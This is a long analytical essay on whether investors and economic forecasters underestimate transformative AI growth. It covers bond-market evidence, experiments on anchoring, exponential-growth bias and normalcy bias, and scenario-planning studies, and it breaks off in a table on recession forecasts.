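Investors have been enthusiastic about AI companies, but very high share prices do not necessarily mean that they expect AI to transform the economy. If AI companies were together worth $10 trillion and their shares cost 25 times their yearly profits, those profits would be $400 billion a year, which is less than 1% of the roughly $50 trillion that the world's workers earn. The companies could make that much by selling useful software in an economy that grows 2% a year, partly by taking business from older firms.

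Faster growth might not raise share prices in general, because it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. If profits grow with the economy, the two effects cancel at an aversion of 1, and share prices fall at an aversion of 2. For example, suppose a share costs 20 times profits when growth is 2%, and investors require a return two percentage points above the safe rate. At an aversion of 2, a rise in expected growth to 10% would raise the required return from 7% to 23% and reduce the share's value to about 8 times profits. A risk of extinction would lower its value further. Because faster growth could move share prices either way, Chow and colleagues prefer bonds as a measure of what investors expect. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change around model releases in either the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or the share price of Nvidia, which makes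 AI chips.

Spending on data centres may be better evidence, since companies lose the money if demand never comes. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter in which this spending and the industry's forecasts together imply high but very uncertain expectations of GDP growth. But those forecasts come from the companies doing the spending, and a company may build a data centre mainly to keep up with a rival. Halperin thinks AI could produce something like the dot-com boom, with fast revenue growth for AI companies and no transformation of the economy within five years.

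### Could investors be missing it?

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that low long-term interest rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or that it will come much sooner than markets expect.

Few investors plan 30 years ahead, but they wouldn't have to wait that long to profit from a rise in long-term interest rates. If the real yield on a 30-year bond with a single final payment jumped from 3% to 11%, its price would fall 89%. Anyone who had borrowed such bonds and sold them could buy them back for about a ninth of the price, and could do so as soon as other investors came to expect higher rates too. But that could take many years, during which the investor would have to pay to keep the bet open and an unrelated fall in rates could ruin them.

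The bet is also least attractive to the people most convinced of a transformation. If growth speeds up, they win money when they are already rich, and if humanity goes extinct, they can enjoy the winnings only until then. They may prefer AI shares, or lack the capital to move bond prices. Halperin says people in San Francisco have moved tens of billions of dollars on their beliefs about AI, but the market for US government debt is worth tens of trillions.

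The theory itself may be wrong about how people would react. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI led to treatments for ageing, people might save more to afford them. Others who feared a catastrophe might save for the outcomes in which they survive. Economists disagree even about whether rates would rise or fall. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025) found that people competing for wealth ahead of transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough.

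### How much doubt a 3% rate leaves room for

Even if the standard theory is right and investors are well informed, bond prices hide unlikely futures much as a median does. Suppose investors think the economy will grow at either 2% or 10% a year for the next 30 years. In the fast case they will be 17 times richer, so a bond's final payment will matter little to them. They therefore value the bond mostly for what it would be worth to them in the ordinary case. With impatience of 1% and an aversion of 1, the 30-year real rate would be:

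| Chance of 10% growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 14% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 11.1% |

Real rates near 3% are good evidence that investors as a group don't consider such growth likely, but they are hardly any evidence against a 14% chance of it, which would raise rates by only half a percentage point. The 10-year real yield rose by about that much between March and July 2026.

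Investors appear to agree with the official central forecasts, which suggests that those forecasts aren't just a product of mandates. This agreement is weaker evidence that investors have considered transformative AI and rejected it, because a trader who had never thought about the possibility would pay nearly the same price for a 30-year bond as one who had studied it and put the odds at one in seven.

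## Experiments on anchoring, salience and normalcy bias

Experiments can sometimes distinguish considered judgement from habit, which bond prices can't. The experimenter changes something that shouldn't matter, such as a random number or the wording of a question, and checks whether the answers change. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, but mostly with students and rarely with people whose job is to forecast decades ahead.

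### Anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They first guessed whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in a group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% in a group that saw it stop at 65. A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number moved the median estimate by 20 points. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

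Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. In the Many Labs project (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated a later version of the experiment in 36 samples, asking participants to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest, and found larger effects than the original study had.

The 2% growth trend, unlike a random number from a wheel, contains information about future growth. A forecaster with weak evidence about AI should therefore start from the trend and stay close to it. Anchoring is an error only if the forecaster stays close despite knowing enough to move further away. To test whether professionals make this error, researchers need many forecasts that they can compare with outcomes.

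Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, used forecasts of monthly US statistics such as retail sales and consumer confidence, from the early 1990s to 2006. They suspected that forecasters stay too close to last month's figure. If so,

published forecast = (1 − w) × best estimate + w × last month's figure,

where w is the weight on the anchor. Suppose an index stood at 100 last month and everything the forecasters know points to 110. With w at 40%, they publish 106. On average the index then comes in 4 points above the forecast, and anyone who noticed that the forecast was 6 points above last month's figure could have predicted the miss.

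Campbell and Sharpe found misses of this kind in eight of ten series. Forecasters gave last month's figure a weight of about 40% for consumer confidence and 20% for retail sales. Bond traders seem to have corrected for the error, because yields in the minutes after each release responded only to the unpredictable part of the surprise. Campbell and Sharpe warn that forecasters weren't necessarily irrational, since they may have had incentives to be cautious.

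Hess and Orbe (2011), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, repeated the anchoring test on 23 series. They then used only data available at the time to correct the forecasts for any lean towards last month's figure, which should improve them if the bias is real. The correction significantly improved the forecasts for two series and significantly worsened them for two others. Hess and Orbe call the bias a statistical artefact, because the test accounts only for the past values of a single series, while analysts also use other statistics. The analysts' forecasts beat the best time-series models in every case.

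In Hess and Orbe's algebra, information from other statistics produces apparent anchoring only when analysts respond to it too weakly. If analysts gave that information full weight, their errors would be unrelated to anything they knew at the time, including the gap between their forecast and last month's figure. So the analysts may have been somewhat too cautious without being attached to last month's number in particular. *Exceeding Expectations* (Birz, Dutta and Yu, 2015) again reports anchoring in survey forecasts of economic statistics, so the dispute isn't over.

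Even the largest effect Campbell and Sharpe found would be too small to explain official growth forecasts by itself. A forecaster who privately expected 5% growth and put 40% of the weight on a 2% trend would publish 3.8%. To publish 2.1%, the forecaster would have to put 97% of the weight on the trend. Anchoring could still matter earlier, when forecasters form their private expectations, but monthly forecasts are weak evidence about that stage. The people who make them see the outcome within weeks and can learn from it, whereas the Social Security actuaries will never see most of the 75 years they project.

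Anchoring may do more to narrow the range around a forecast. In studies that Tversky and Kahneman review, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained a quantity such as the level of a share index. The true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time, and statistically sophisticated people made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from their best guess, adjust up and down to set the limits, and stop too soon. This could help explain the Trustees' narrow range for productivity growth, although averaging over 65 years is also a good reason for it.

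### Compounding growth

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reviews the research, which took off with a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria. Participants saw an index of air pollution for five consecutive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They then used intuition to predict its value five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so the right answer was around 25,000. In some versions of the experiment, 90% of participants guessed less than half the right answer, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth.

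A later critic pointed out that pollution doesn't have to grow exponentially, so participants in the original experiment who expected it to level off weren't making a mathematical mistake. But participants also underestimated growth in later experiments with savings, debts and duckweed spreading over a pond. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The answers rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 46% on average.

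In a 2009 study that Teichman and Zamir describe, Christandl and Fetchenhauer asked students to estimate the effects of economic growth. Advanced students of economics and business made smaller errors than the others but still guessed too low. About a third of participants multiplied the yearly growth rate by the number of years instead of compounding it. Prizes for accuracy made participants spend longer on the task but did not improve their answers.

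That shortcut does little harm at ordinary growth rates. Over 24 years it gives:

| Annual growth | True size of the economy | Size if growth is added up, not compounded |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 3.4 times |
| 30% | about 540 times | 8.2 times |

Someone who uses it will be nearly right about the economy of recent decades but very wrong about one transformed by AI. They could accept that 10% growth is possible and still not see why it matters for a pension scheme.

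This bias probably doesn't explain the official forecasts themselves, because spreadsheets compound growth correctly. Someone chose CBO's 1.8% growth rate, and choosing the wrong rate is a different error from misunderstanding what a rate leads to. The bias is more likely to affect judgements that people make without calculating, such as how soon a rapidly improving technology will matter, or whether a report should discuss a small chance of very fast growth.

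Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of participants predicted that other people would guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. Feedback works much better. In a study described by Teichman and Zamir, participants predicted the next value of a series 100 times, learned the right answer each time, and became very accurate. Hertwig argues that psychologists judge human reasoning too negatively because their standard methods leave no room for practice. This is a fair criticism of applying the laboratory results to people who forecast next month's retail sales, but it is less reassuring about forecasts for 2080, because nobody can practise those.

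People also sometimes extrapolate too strongly. In experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues (2023), summarised in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), participants forecast a series that tended to return to its average. They expected departures from the average to last longer than they actually did, and the error was worse in longer-term forecasts. For example, suppose growth is two percentage points above normal and half of the remaining excess disappears each year. After five years, 0.06 points should be left, but a person who thinks a fifth disappears each year will expect 0.66. In forecasts about AI, this error would make forecasters too calm after a long stretch of 2% growth and too excited after two or three good years.

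### Salience and small risks

When people can't calculate a probability, they often judge it by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman call the availability heuristic. In one demonstration, participants heard a list of well-known men and women and judged whether it included more men or more women. They wrongly chose whichever sex had the more famous names. Tversky and Kahneman add that seeing a house on fire probably raises a person's estimate of the risk of fire more than reading about a fire in the newspaper.

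When an event has no precedent, people have to imagine examples instead of remembering them. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which participants estimated how many different committees could be formed from a group of ten people. The median guess was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both, because every choice of two people leaves a group of eight. Participants guessed higher for small committees because these are easier to picture. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people may likewise grossly underestimate the risk of an undertaking if its dangers are hard to imagine.

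No living economist remembers growth in a rich country rising several-fold, and it is hard to picture what people would buy in an economy growing 30% a year. The availability heuristic could therefore lead economists to underestimate the chance of transformative growth. But AI has been highly salient since 2022, and anyone who follows the news can easily imagine machines taking over office work, even if they can't imagine the resulting national accounts. The experiments don't show which of these images economists draw on when they forecast.

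Some people treat a small enough risk as zero. In 1977 the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues offered participants insurance against losses of different sizes and probabilities, with the average loss held constant. People were more willing to insure against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, as if they didn't worry about a probability until it passed some threshold. In 1993 McClelland, Schulze and Coursey ran experiments with real money and found that some participants would pay nothing to insure against an unlikely loss, while others offered far more than the average loss. A group of forecasters could split in the same way, with some leaving transformative AI out entirely and others focusing almost entirely on it.

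Threshold neglect would explain why a forecaster omits an outcome with a probability of 1% or less. It fits the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey less well. On average, they gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance, and few people would treat a 14% chance of their house burning down as zero. But the economists may have thought transformative growth was much less likely than rapid progress.

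In another experiment, participants preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance). They also underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely events would happen. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people start from the probability of a single event and adjust too little for the number of events.

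Sceptics can use this finding against predictions of explosive growth, which require several things to go right together. But it also applies to long projections of steady growth, which require every decade to pass without a lasting break in the trend. If each decade has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance of getting through 75 years without a break is only about 68%. The 95% is illustrative, but someone who is confident about each decade could easily be overconfident about the whole period.

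### Normalcy bias

The idea of normalcy bias comes from disaster research and rests on a different kind of evidence. Haim Omer and Nahman Alon used the term in a 1994 article arguing that disaster management and trauma treatment should preserve and restore the continuity of people's lives. They called this the continuity principle and described two mistakes that interfere with it. Normalcy bias leads people to underestimate how likely or how large a disruption will be, while "abnormalcy bias" leads them to underestimate how well victims will cope afterward.

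Sociologists had observed the first of these long before. Thomas Drabek interviewed families who had left their homes when a flood struck Denver in 1965. Many at first disbelieved the warnings, or carried on with what they were doing while they tried to confirm them through neighbours, relatives or the television. Later studies of evacuations describe similar delays.

The evidence for normalcy bias comes from observing people under immediate threat. Nobody randomly assigned some families to receive a false warning, so the studies can't separate a reluctance to believe in disaster from a wish to check, which is sensible because most people have heard many more false alarms than true ones. Researchers also usually arrive after a disaster, when every delay looks like a mistake, and seldom interview people who ignored a warning when no disaster followed. There is no standard experiment on normalcy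 bias that other laboratories can repeat, like the wheel of fortune experiment on anchoring.

Evacuation studies are weak support for the claim that normalcy bias affects economic forecasts, though the same tendency might operate in both settings. A family in a flood has minutes to decide, usually with poor information and in great fear, whereas an economist forecasting the 2040s has months, a library and colleagues to check the work. Potlogea and Ho's inclusion of normalcy bias among the possible reasons that investors spend less on AI than they should according to the pair's model is a hypothesis. To count as evidence, it would have to predict something that ordinary scepticism about the model doesn't.

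Omer and Alon's other bias, abnormalcy bias, deserves more attention in arguments about AI. Forecasters may be showing it when they assume that mass automation would ruin people, with no new work or change in policy to reduce the harm.

### Judgements about AI

Recent research on AI forecasts has tested the effects of question wording more than those of random anchors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the median was more than 69 years later. The two questions aren't equivalent, because machines might be able to do most professions long before the last one is automated. But the gap is so large that some respondents probably hadn't connected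 the two answers.

Tversky and Kahneman made a cleaner comparison by keeping the event the same and changing only the form of the question. They used 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of exceeding the truth. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds for each. The second group would have answered 9 to 1 if the form of the question made no difference, but their median answer was 3 to 1. They may have anchored on even odds and adjusted too little.

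*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a similar result. AI researchers guessed other AI researchers' forecasts about AI systems with subjective experience. Some guessed the median probability that such a system would exist by 2034. Their median guess was 50%, but the true median was 25%. Others guessed the median year by which researchers gave it an even chance, and their median guess of 2050 was exactly right. Members of the public who guessed the researchers' probability for 2034 also had a median guess of 50%.

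People tend to say 50% when they have little idea how likely something is. *Cognitive uncertainty* reports experiments on lotteries, inference and prediction in which people adjusted their answers too little to the facts and gave answers too close to a middle option, especially when they were unsure how to work out the answer. This leads people to overestimate the chance of unlikely events. The 14% chance that economists gave to rapid AI progress could be too high for this reason. A respondent with no firm opinion might have started by giving each of the survey's three scenarios a one-third chance, then lowered the figure for rapid progress.

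The same drift could produce the opposite error in a growth forecast, where the obvious default is 2%. An economist who is unsure how AI would affect growth might therefore overstate the chance of rapid AI progress and understate its effect on growth. This would closely resemble the pattern Karger and colleagues found, in which economists expected AI to advance a great deal and the economy to stay near its trend. But economists who had thought carefully about weak links and slow adoption would make similar forecasts. Neither study included questions about economic growth, so they can't show which explanation is right.

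### Bias or justified caution

Psychologists have found that people ignore base rates at least as readily as they cling to them. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants read short sketches of people drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each was to be an engineer. Some participants were told that 70% of the group were engineers and others that only 30% were, but their answers were almost the same. One sketch contained nothing that pointed to either profession, and participants in both conditions still gave the man it described a 50% chance of being an engineer. When they had no sketch, participants used the 70% and 30% correctly.

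Like the sketch of Dick, a detailed story about AI can draw attention away from 150 years of steady growth even when it adds little evidence. Detail can also make a story seem more probable when it should make it seem less so. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this the conjunction fallacy. In one of its experiments, professional forecasters rated a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union as more likely when the question also included a Russian invasion of Poland. Similarly, an account of AI that goes from automated programming to automated research to robot factories seems more plausible with each added step, even though each step can only make the whole account less probable.

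So an economist who hears such an account and keeps to 2% may be resisting a bias. But people also sometimes underreact to good evidence. For example, an urn might hold balls of two colours, two-thirds of them one colour and a third the other. If 20 draws produce 12 red balls and 8 white, the odds that the urn is mostly red are 16 to 1, but people's estimates are far lower. People tend to overreact to descriptions that feel typical and underreact to dry statistics, and the evidence about AI includes plenty of both. With so many effects pointing in different directions, a psychologist could explain a forecast of either 2% or 20% after the fact.

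Experiments on the forecasters themselves would be more informative. A researcher could give a random half of a group of economists the number 1% and the rest 12%, ask whether growth in the 2050s will be above or below that number, and then ask for a forecast. If the number mattered as much as it did in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the two groups' forecasts would differ by about four percentage points. If they differed by a tenth of a point, the economists would have resisted an irrelevant anchor, though they might still rely too heavily on the 2% growth rate they all know.

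The researcher could also ask some economists for the growth rate in 2050 and others for the size of the economy. Another option is to ask some for the growth rate they think has a 10% chance of being exceeded, and others for the chance that growth exceeds 10%. Economists with settled views should give consistent answers whichever question they get.

The experiment should also test whether economists respond to relevant evidence, because a forecaster who never changes their mind would pass a test that varies only irrelevant details. Researchers could first ask economists how much their forecasts should change if they saw evidence such as several years of rising TFP in industries that use AI heavily, and then show them that evidence. Economists who are justifiably cautious would revise by about the amount they had stated, and would revise down just as readily if productivity in those industries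 had stalled. Those who are biased towards continuity would agree in advance that the evidence was important, but then find a reason to keep their forecast at 2%.

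## Whether scenario planning widens the range of futures considered

If forecasters stay near the trend partly because other futures are hard to picture, having them describe a few might help. In scenario planning, a group writes a small set of contrasting accounts of how the next ten or thirty years could go, then tests its plans against each one. The French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military took up the method in the 1950s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell later brought it into business.

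In the standard version, planners list the forces that bear on a question and group the related ones together. They pick the two groups that seem most uncertain and most important, and imagine two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. Combining these gives four futures, and the planners write a story about how each comes about.

### Shell and the oil shock

Pierre Wack directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argues that most forecasts fail when a company needs them most because they assume "tomorrow's world will be much like today's". One respected oil company published a range for future oil demand as late as 1978, and demand in 1984 fell far outside it.

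Shell's first scenarios didn't help much either. One continued existing trends, and the others varied economic growth, the taxes that oil-producing countries charged, and demand for coal and nuclear power. Managers saw nothing in them to act on. Wack calls these "first-generation" scenarios because they only quantify uncertainties everyone already knows about, such as whether oil will cost $20 or $40 a barrel.

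The planners then looked at what each oil-producing country would want. They found that no country had both ample reserves and a productive use for all the money it could earn by pumping quickly. Saudi Arabia, for example, might do better to leave oil in the ground than to sell it and bank the proceeds, which inflation would erode. The planners concluded that producers would hold back supply and that prices would rise sharply.

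In 1972 Shell's planners also worked out what would have to happen for the company's business to carry on as usual. Exploration would have to succeed in every region at once, producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers, and no war, accident or surge in demand could require spare capacity. They called this the "three-miracles" scenario. It got the attention of top management, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had learned. Wack decided that scenarios are useless unless they change how managers see the world. For 1973 the planners made the oil price shock their central expectation. It came that autumn, about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had assumed.

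This is a planner's account of one company's success, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without scenarios. Harvard Business Review (2013) says more cautiously that the planners had "to some extent envisioned" the decade's turmoil.

A budget office could copy the three-miracles exercise by listing what would keep growth near 1.8%. Shell's managers needed all three miracles, but steady growth might need only one of several fairly ordinary things, such as slow adoption of AI or essential tasks that machines can't do, so the result would be less dramatic. The list would still show which of these the office was relying on.

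### Experiments on scenarios

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that there are 23 distinct ways of building scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them. Existing experiments have produced conflicting results on whether scenarios make people less sure of their forecasts.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, reports that using scenarios widened the confidence ranges MBA students put around their forecasts of quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. The study had no control group, so the ranges may have widened simply because the students thought about the question for longer. A 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek did have a control group and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population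 five decades ahead, and those who used scenarios were more confident than those who didn't. Forecasting the economy of the 2070s is more like that task than like estimating a company's profits for next year.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, though the students rated that quality themselves. Because the study examined how people choose, it provides little evidence on whether scenario planning leads them to consider a wider range of futures.

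The best evidence on professionals comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran one-day workshops at three US transport agencies that were deciding on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The experts included company executives and government planners. In the first two workshops, each expert said three times whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were, before seeing any scenario, after working through one, and after hearing about all of them.

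Many experts changed their judgements, but their average confidence barely changed. At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements changed after the experts had seen all the scenarios, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. Experts who had been certain beforehand were the least likely to change their judgements. After a single scenario, 37% of their judgements changed, compared with 71% of all judgements. An economist who is sure that growth will stay at 2% might be just as hard to persuade.

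The third workshop produced a more useful change. Its 27 experts chose between committing money to specific projects and investing more flexibly. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50% after the experts considered several scenarios. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some of this shift may therefore have come from a day of discussion rather than the scenarios.

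Scenarios may also help people respond once a break has begun. In a business simulation in Healey and Hodgkinson's *Overcoming strategic persistence* (2024), scenario analysis helped players switch to a new strategy after their old one had stopped working.

### When the story is too convincing

Schoemaker suggests that scenarios counter overconfidence by using the conjunction fallacy, which makes detailed stories seem more likely than they are. A vivid story about an unlikely future can widen the range of futures people consider when that range is too narrow. But the two errors may not be the same size, and a convincing enough story could leave people expecting the unlikely future.

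The port workshop gives some support to this worry. Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned experts within each type of organisation to scenarios. When experts changed their judgement of an investment that suited their scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, they became less favourable 69% of the time. Nobody had told them that their scenario was more likely than the others. The result is partly circular, because the same experts had voted on which investments suited the scenario. A legislator who read only about mass unemployment, or only about a boom, might shift in the same way.

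### Scenarios that resemble the present

People can also write several scenarios that are all variations on what they already expect. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which had long led American human spaceflight, asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of private companies and other countries entering the field. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre kept its dominant role. SpaceX, a private company, carried its first NASA astronauts into orbit in 2020.

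Chermack and colleagues take this case from a study co-written by a NASA insider of more than thirty years. The effort was not a complete failure, since the idea that the centre could link NASA with private and foreign partners gained support and led to new alliances and a chief technologist post.

The wording of scenario-planning instructions may help keep the range of futures narrow. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, had people in a simulated planning exercise give extreme high and low values for outcomes such as British deaths from coronavirus. Some were asked for extreme values that were still "probable", others for "plausible" values, and others for "surprising" ones. The probable and plausible values did not differ significantly, but the surprising ones were more extreme. Scenario planners ask for plausible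 futures because they hope this will take people beyond what seems probable. But people judge plausibility largely by what has happened before, so growth several times faster than any rich country has sustained won't seem plausible. Asking for surprising futures instead seems to widen the range, though the experiment doesn't show that the wider values were more accurate.

### Four AI scenarios for the US budget

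In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) apply scenarios to the federal budget. They start from CBO's 30-year projection, in which federal debt rises from 101% to 175% of GDP, and add further effects of AI.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
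| CBO baseline | – | – | – | 175 |
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 pp | none | everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| 2. More inequality | 0.5 pp | none | the top fifth | 126 |
| 3. Job losses, new jobs | 0.5 pp | 2% | the top fifth | about 126 |
| 4. Permanent job losses | 1 pp | 6% | owners of capital in the top fifth | 126 |

The fourth scenario has twice as much extra productivity growth as the second, but debt is no lower because all the new income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15% of that income in tax, compared with 26% if it went to the top fifth as a mix of wages and capital income.

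The lower debt also depends on Congress doing very little. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, so they would fall behind workers' incomes. Congress has usually kept taxes and much of its spending roughly stable relative to GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory.

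#### Is the range anchored to the baseline?

Dynan and colleagues take the effect of an extra half point of productivity growth from CBO's analysis of alternative scenarios. For the fourth scenario, they double the effects from the second, then adjust for tax. Doubling gives a reasonable approximation for one extra point of growth, but scaling up the same way would be no use for estimating the effects of eight extra points.

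The scenarios cover a narrow range of growth. Three of the four have the same extra productivity growth. In the fourth scenario, GDP after ten years is 9% higher than CBO projects. This adds slightly less than 0.9 percentage points to annual growth and would raise CBO's 1.8% to about 2.7%, still below the White House's central forecast of 3.0%. After 30 years GDP is 35% higher, only a little more than the 32% gain that the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches by 2030.

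Dynan and colleagues name three scenarios they chose not to explore: AI has little effect, AI helps lower earners most, and people use their higher pay to work less. All three would put less pressure on the government than the scenarios they included. Their list of omitted scenarios doesn't include much faster growth.

They made these choices to illustrate effects that had recently attracted scholarly and popular attention, and to ask how fiscal policy might respond to each. Starting from CBO's projection also lets Congress compare the results with figures it already uses. The scenarios go well beyond official projections in some respects. In the third, AI has displaced about 3 million workers at any given time, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs lost to competition from China between 2000 and 2007. The fourth combines faster growth with a falling labour share, which none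 of the Social Security Trustees' three cases does.

So the range is wide for jobs and inequality but narrow for growth. Anchoring on CBO's projection could explain the narrow range. But the economists could also have written the same four scenarios after considering 10% growth and deciding it was too unlikely to study. Asking the economists what growth rate would surprise them would help show which explanation is right.

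#### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Dynan and colleagues assign no probabilities because they think doing so is "exceedingly difficult". This avoids false precision, but readers may supply their own probabilities. Someone who treated the four scenarios as equally likely would expect AI to add 0.625 percentage points a year to productivity growth beyond CBO's 0.1. Nobody has argued for that number, which depends on how many scenarios the paper includes. Adding a fifth scenario with 10% growth would raise it considerably.

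### Remedies

#### Unweighted scenarios

Researchers have tested scenarios without probabilities more than the other remedies. The experiments suggest that scenarios can change people's minds and make them favour flexibility, but they don't suggest that scenarios reliably widen forecasts or make them more accurate. Requiring an office to publish scenarios wouldn't guarantee that anyone used them. According to a summary by Chermack and colleagues, Wade and co-authors examined climate scenarios from 24 large Australian companies and found that many treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise. Most gave little detail about their assumptions or how the results had informed their strategy.

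#### Probability-weighted baselines

A budget office could instead give each future a probability and publish the average. Suppose it gave CBO's baseline a 60% chance, the first AI scenario 30% and the fourth 10%. Expected debt would be

0.6 × 175 + 0.3 × 136 + 0.1 × 126 ≈ 158% of GDP.

These weights are only illustrative, but they show a weakness of the method. The average looks like mildly good news and doesn't show the 10% chance that 6% of workers lose their jobs permanently. The office would have to publish the probabilities too, so that others could dispute them and check over many forecasts whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time.

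None of the scenario experiments tested such a baseline, but researchers have tested ways to improve the ranges that forecasters publish. *Unpacking the Future* reports that people's 90% confidence ranges typically capture only 50–60% of outcomes, and proposes a simple procedure that produces wider ranges.

#### Conditional forecasts with warning signs

A conditional forecast could include a list of early signs that its condition was coming true. For the fourth scenario, these might include a rising capital share of income and a fall in the number of people working or looking for work. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East recommends this kind of monitoring, which it compares to pilots using radar, but does not test whether it works.

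Dynan and colleagues suggest laws that take effect automatically when warning signs appear. Aid for displaced workers could begin if unemployment stayed above a set level, or the government could start buying shares in companies if the capital share of income passed a threshold. Legislators who disagree about the odds of mass automation could still agree on a trigger. But unemployment rises only after people have lost their jobs, and an ordinary recession might set off a badly chosen trigger.

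#### Policies that work in several scenarios

The government could also adopt policies now that would be useful in many possible futures, and scenarios seem to lead people towards such policies. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery under uncertainty. Those who used scenarios chose strategies that worked across the full range of conditions more often than those who used forecasts. The experiment did not test how well a government would do if it followed their advice.

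For AI, Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small, with help for displaced workers and public purchases of shares. Elmendorf told The Center Square that he would focus on training and job placement, because the country has needed better versions of both for decades. He would revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, and open it to people who lose jobs for any reason. In 2021 the programme had $634 million and served about 107,000 workers, or roughly $5,900 each. At that rate, helping the 3 million people displaced in the third scenario would cost about $18 billion a year, less than 1% of the deficits CBO projects.

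Shell's planners wrote "phantom" scenarios in which the oil shock came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared for it. A training programme would probably pass this test, since people will keep losing jobs to trade and older technologies even if AI has less effect than expected.

But a policy that works in all four scenarios may fail in a scenario outside that set. Retraining helps if new jobs exist, as in the third scenario. It would help much less in an economy where machines could do nearly all the work, and none of the four scenarios describes such an economy.

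Elmendorf also said he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effects on taxes and spending, even as it debated AI safety and national security. He called Congress "definitely behind". This is one former official's impression, from an interview in the month his paper came out. He hopes the paper will start a discussion of these effects.

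## How economic forecasters perform at turning points, and their incentives

Transformative AI would break the growth trend, and forecasters' record on the many smaller breaks they have faced suggests how much warning they might give. That record also helps test whether incentives keep forecasts close to the trend, since forecasters who fear standing out should be slow to announce a turn.

### Recessions

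An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted every year in which a country's output fell as a recession. That gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. These are the results for the average private forecast:

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
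|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

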